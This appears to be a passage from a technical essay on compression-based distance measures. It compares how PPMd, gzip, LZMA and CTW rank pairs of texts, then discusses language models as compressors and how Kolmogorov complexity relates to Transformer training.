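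| Compressor | Rank correlation with PPMd | Average distance | Distances of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPMd | | 0.787 | 2.8% |
| gzip | 0.958 | 0.769 | 0.7% |
| LZMA | 0.918 | 0.672 | 0.0% |
| CTW | 0.884 | 0.932 | 38.1% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two compressors put the pairs in the same order. The orders are very similar, but the distances are not, so a distance of 0.9 means little unless you know which compressor produced it. A shared design doesn't explain the agreement, because gzip agrees with PPMd more closely than CTW does, even though only PPMd and CTW work by prediction.

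The compressors might still agree for a trivial reason, such as how often each letter occurs. To control for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response, which preserves its length and letter frequencies but destroys the order. They then removed the part of each PPMd distance that was predictable from the shuffled texts. Across all 703 pairs of 38 models, the remainder had a rank correlation of 0.79 with a neural network's measure of difference in meaning, compared with 0.66 before the correction.

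Pairs of models that were further apart on the remainder also made the same mistakes less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. After controlling for difference in meaning and for ability, the correlation averaged only −0.216, but it was negative on all ten. This is good evidence that PPMd was measuring something about the models, though Tieman and Markou did not repeat the test with the other compressors.

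They also made artificial sequences in which they knew what was shared. Some pairs shared exact phrases, and others shared only the tendencies for one byte to follow another. When sequences shared those tendencies, the proportion of the compressed size saved rose by 0.128 with PPMd, but by only 0.043 with CTW, 0.038 with LZMA and 0.034 with gzip. For sequences of 1,302 bytes, the increase was 0.162 with PPMd and 0.016 with CTW, while for sequences of 4,000 bytes it was 0.130 and 0.136. So two compressors that give different results for short sequences can give similar results with enough data, at least when both can detect the pattern.

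None of the four programs would detect the formula behind the digits of π, or the 1,000 bits shared by the random line and the point. So even when all four find nothing in common between two files, the files may still share information that none of the programs can detect.

### Neural networks as compressors

Any program that predicts the next symbol can be turned into a compressor, because a symbol with predicted probability p takes about log 1/p bits to encode. As *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* notes, a language model therefore gives an upper bound on K, but only relative to a decoder that already contains the model.

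Neural networks compress text much better than older programs do. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) reports that gzip reduces a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, while the best entry in a public contest, which uses neural networks, reduces it to about 97 megabytes. Both figures include the size of the program.

Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff (2024), in *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification*, used large language models as the compressors in NCD and classified each text according to its nearest neighbours. How well a model compressed text did not reliably predict how accurately it classified. The 2026 survey suggests this is likely because two texts joined end to end look unlike anything in the model's training data. The joint size can then be too large even when each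 text compresses well separately, as with compressor 3 in the invented example.

The survey's own experiments, which used conventional compressors, show how much depends on other choices. Compared with gzip using NCD and a single nearest neighbour, the best alternative with the same amount of training data raised the proportion of correct answers by 0.013 for malware, 0.170 for news articles and 0.619 for handwritten digits. For the digits, the crucial change was to add two images pixel by pixel instead of joining their files end to end. A higher compression setting in zstandard raised accuracy by only 0.016 on average, so for images at least, how two objects are combined can matter far more than how hard the program compresses them.

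Agreement between language models is also harder to interpret than agreement between gzip and PPMd, which are not trained on any text beforehand. A language model may compress a passage from its training data into very few bits, even if the passage has a high Kolmogorov complexity. Two models trained on much the same web pages would then agree because of the text they share. A better test would train networks on separate collections of text and compare the distances they produce on a third collection.

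Counting the network itself as part of the description would remove some of this advantage. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that the length of a Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can be measured in ways that make the shortest total description approach the best possible one, up to a constant, as the network's resources grow. If training always found the shortest description, large enough networks would give nearly the same answers wherever they started.

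Training can fail to find a network with a short description even when one exists. On a simple algorithmic task, Shaw and colleagues built such a network by hand, and it worked well on new inputs. Their measure favored this network, but standard training methods starting from random weights failed to find a solution like it. Networks trained by the same methods may therefore agree partly because they miss the same patterns.
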